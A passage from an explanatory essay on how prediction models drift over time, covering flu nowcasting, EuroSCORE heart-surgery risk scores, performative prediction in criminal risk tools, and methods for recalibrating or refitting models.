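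Other researchers made better use of search data by combining it with past flu levels. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, added Flu Trends to a model based on past flu levels and cut its out-of-sample error by 16.0% to 52.7%. The ARGO model of Yang, Santillana and Kou, in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, combines an autoregression with search data. It refits its weights on a sliding two-year window and, according to The Living Library, clearly beat Flu Trends between 2009 and 2015.

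### Heart surgery

Recht writes that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. The source cited for how quickly this happens is a study of clinical guidelines rather than risk scores, so heart surgery provides more direct evidence. Surgeons in Europe built EuroSCORE from data on patients who had operations in 1995. It uses age, heart function, the urgency of the operation and other risk factors to estimate a patient's chance of dying in hospital.

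Hickey and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery*, applied its logistic version to 317,292 operations in England and Wales.

| | 2001–02 | 2010–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Average predicted death rate | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Actual death rate | 4.1% | 2.8% |

The predicted death rate rose because surgeons were operating on older and sicker patients. The actual rate fell, so by the end the score predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. The score ranked patients by risk well throughout, with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.85.

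Inaccurate predicted death rates matter because health services use such scores to judge hospitals. In 2010–11, a hospital with an average mix of patients and a death rate of 5.6%, twice the national rate, would have looked 26% better than expected. A revised score, EuroSCORE II, followed in 2012, with new coefficients estimated from 22,381 patients who had operations in 2010. The old score had predicted that 7.6% of these patients would die, but 3.9% did.

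More flexible models drift too, though not always as far. Davis and colleagues (2017) fitted seven regression and machine learning models to predict kidney injury among patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003, then tracked the models' performance over the next nine years. All seven continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, and all came to overestimate the risk, but the error kept growing for the regressions and stayed small for the random forest and the neural network.

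A model's ability to rank patients by risk can also decline over time. Guo and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on later patients up to 2019. AUC fell most for sepsis, by 0.09. Methods designed to find relationships that stay stable over time did no better than ordinary training on all the data up to 2016.

### Predictions that change the outcome

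A surgeon's risk score can also change what it predicts, if it leads the surgeon to cancel the operation. Epidemic forecasts have the same problem when people react to them by staying at home. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) gave the general case a formal definition in *Performative Prediction*. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of people and outcomes that results when decision-makers use that model. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

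PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss on one case Z. In ordinary training, the distribution D is fixed. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model has a smaller loss on D(θ*), so retraining on D(θ*) would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the distribution changes little enough when the model changes, and if the loss is smooth and strongly convex.

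Suppose 20% of a group of defendants would reoffend if judges had no score. Judges treat people with higher scores more harshly, and each point of predicted risk adds 0.3 points to the actual rate, through lost jobs, for example. With a prediction of p, the rate becomes

q = 0.20 + 0.3p

The first model predicts that 20% of people will reoffend, and 26% do. After retraining, the model predicts 26%, and 27.8% reoffend. With further retraining, the prediction and the reoffending rate both converge to 28.6%. An auditor would then find the score perfectly calibrated, although it has raised the reoffending rate by 8.6 points.

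In this example, a prediction of 12.5% gives the smallest squared loss, smaller than the stable model's, even though it leads to an actual rate of 23.8%. Understating the risk reduces the error because it lowers the actual rate, and a lower rate is easier to predict.

There is evidence that bail and arrest increase reoffending, though it isn't uniform. Wang and colleagues cite work by Gupta and others in Pennsylvania, which found that requiring money bail raised reoffending by 6% to 9%. But in Philadelphia and Miami, Dobbie and colleagues (2018) found no detectable overall effect of pretrial release on future crime, because release allowed more crime before trial and reduced it afterwards.

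Liberman, Kirk and Kim (2014) examined the effect of arrest itself, using data from the same Chicago study as Montana and colleagues. They matched 43 young people who had just had their first arrest with 126 similar ones who had not been arrested. The arrest increased later offending, and it increased later arrests by much more, which suggests that the police watched these young people more closely. Most risk tools count past arrests, so an arrest raises a person's later score both directly and by making further arrests more likely. The sample is small, and matching can't rule out differences that the survey didn't measure.

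In an essay for the policy journal Vital City, Sampson describes a "character trap", in which someone is denied bail, a job or a flat because of an inflated score, and the lost opportunities then make the prediction come true.

In medicine the feedback often goes the other way. Suppose a score correctly assigns some patients a 30% risk, and doctors give them a treatment that halves it. The hospital then observes 15% and recalibrates the score to 15%. If doctors now stop treating these patients, the risk goes back to 30%. The recalibrated score matched past outcomes but led to harm because it had no input for treatment.

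### Recalibrating and refitting

Suppose a score gives 800 people a 20% risk of arrest and 200 people a 60% risk, so it predicts 160 + 120 = 280 arrests. Later records show 100 arrests in the lower-risk group and 75 in the higher-risk group, 175 in all.

The simplest recalibration changes only the intercept, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Halving the odds turns 20% (odds of 0.25) into 11.1%, and 60% (odds of 1.5) into 42.9%. The predicted total is now 89 + 86 = 175, which is right, but it is too low for the lower group and too high for the higher group. A second parameter fixes this:

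new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Fitting the two groups gives a = −0.84 and b = 0.80, which reproduce the actual rates of 12.5% and 37.5%. An old score of 40% becomes 24%. Because b is positive, recalibration can correct the rates without changing the order in which people are ranked.

It also can't correct for a change in how individual predictors relate to the outcome. The next table uses the coefficients that Montana and colleagues published for each cohort. The first row is a person whose predictors are all zero, and each later row raises one predictor by one unit. The middle column keeps the older cohort's model but replaces its intercept, −0.770, with the younger cohort's, −1.696.

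| Person | Older cohort's model | Intercept corrected | Younger cohort's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictors at zero | 31.6% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Lower self-control | 38.5% | 19.8% | 20.2% |
| Single caregiver | 35.2% | 17.7% | 26.5% |
| First-generation immigrant caregiver | 22.0% | 10.0% | 22.4% |

The correction works almost perfectly for self-control. For the child of an immigrant, the outdated model was nearly right, because the fall in arrests and the change in this predictor's effect cancelled out. The correction halves that prediction, making it too low. Refitting the whole model would avoid this error but give noisier estimates. The new coefficient for immigrant caregivers has a standard error of 0.23, so the 22.4% estimate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 31%.

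Davis and colleagues (2019) built a test that chooses the simplest adequate update for a given set of recent cases. In simulations, it generally chose an intercept correction when only the outcome rate had changed, and a refit when the predictors' effects had changed. On real hospital data, it sometimes chose a simpler update than later results justified when it had few recent cases.

Choosing how recent the data should be involves a similar compromise. Montana and colleagues suggest giving older cases less weight. If the weight falls by 10% for each year of age, the weighted average age of the cases is nine years, so when the rate is falling by half a point a year, the estimate is 4.5 points too high. If the weight falls by 30% a year, the estimate is 1.2 points too high, but it is as noisy as a plain average over about six years of cases, compared with 19 years for the 10% weighting.

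Refitting is also limited by how long outcomes take to observe. Official flu figures come within weeks, which is why frequent refitting worked so well for ARGO. A forecaster who predicts arrests between ages 17 and 24 has complete outcomes only for people who turned 17 at least about eight years ago, however often they refit the model. Shorter forecasts reduce the delay. Many agencies refit far less often than their data allow. New York City's tool for predicting whether defendants would return to court dated from 2003 and was not updated until 2020.

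In a second 2013 paper on the English and Welsh heart operations, *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, Hickey and colleagues compared leaving the model alone, refitting it periodically, refitting it on a moving window, and using a dynamic logistic regression. The dynamic regression treats the coefficients as a state and adjusts them a little with each new batch of patients. The intercept fell steadily over the decade. The effect of an urgent operation stayed about the same, while the effects of poor heart function and of surgery on the aorta shrank. Hickey and colleagues concluded that either periodic refitting or a dynamic model was necessary to keep the predictions calibrated.

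### Terms for time and a state for each person

Refitting captures a change only after it has happened. To anticipate one, a forecaster can add calendar year or birth year to the regression and extend the trend, but the two have different implications. If arrests fell because policing changed, everyone's risk fell in the same years. If they fell because later-born children had less exposure to lead, a 40-year-old born before exposure fell has the same risk as before. Any two of age, birth year and calendar year determine the third, so no amount of data can separate their straight-line trends without an outside assumption.

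Measuring the causes would remove the need for that assumption. Sampson wants tools to include how the effects of risk factors change across cohorts, and calls for research on how social and institutional change alters behaviour. He concedes that this won't be easy, and the neighbourhood measures that Montana and colleagues tried didn't help. He also wants courts to pay attention to absolute risk, and governments to focus less on predicting individual criminality and more on the conditions that prevent crime.

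A model can also keep a state for each person, such as their health or criminal record, and update it as new information comes in. *A dynamical systems analysis of criminal behavior* (McMillon, Morenoff and colleagues, 2025) applies the mathematics of changing systems to a national survey that has followed the same young Americans for years. It is easier to test in medicine whether a longer history makes individual predictions more accurate. Paige and colleagues (2017) pooled 38 studies with 191,445 adults and more than a million measurements of blood pressure and cholesterol. Adding each person's past measurements to their latest ones raised the C-index, a version of the AUC for outcomes over time, by only 0.004.

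A small gain in ranking may still be worth having, but tracking each person's state doesn't protect a model when the outcome rates for people in the same state change. Surgeons entered each patient's current age and heart function into EuroSCORE, but it overpredicted deaths because the death rate for patients of the same age and condition had fallen.
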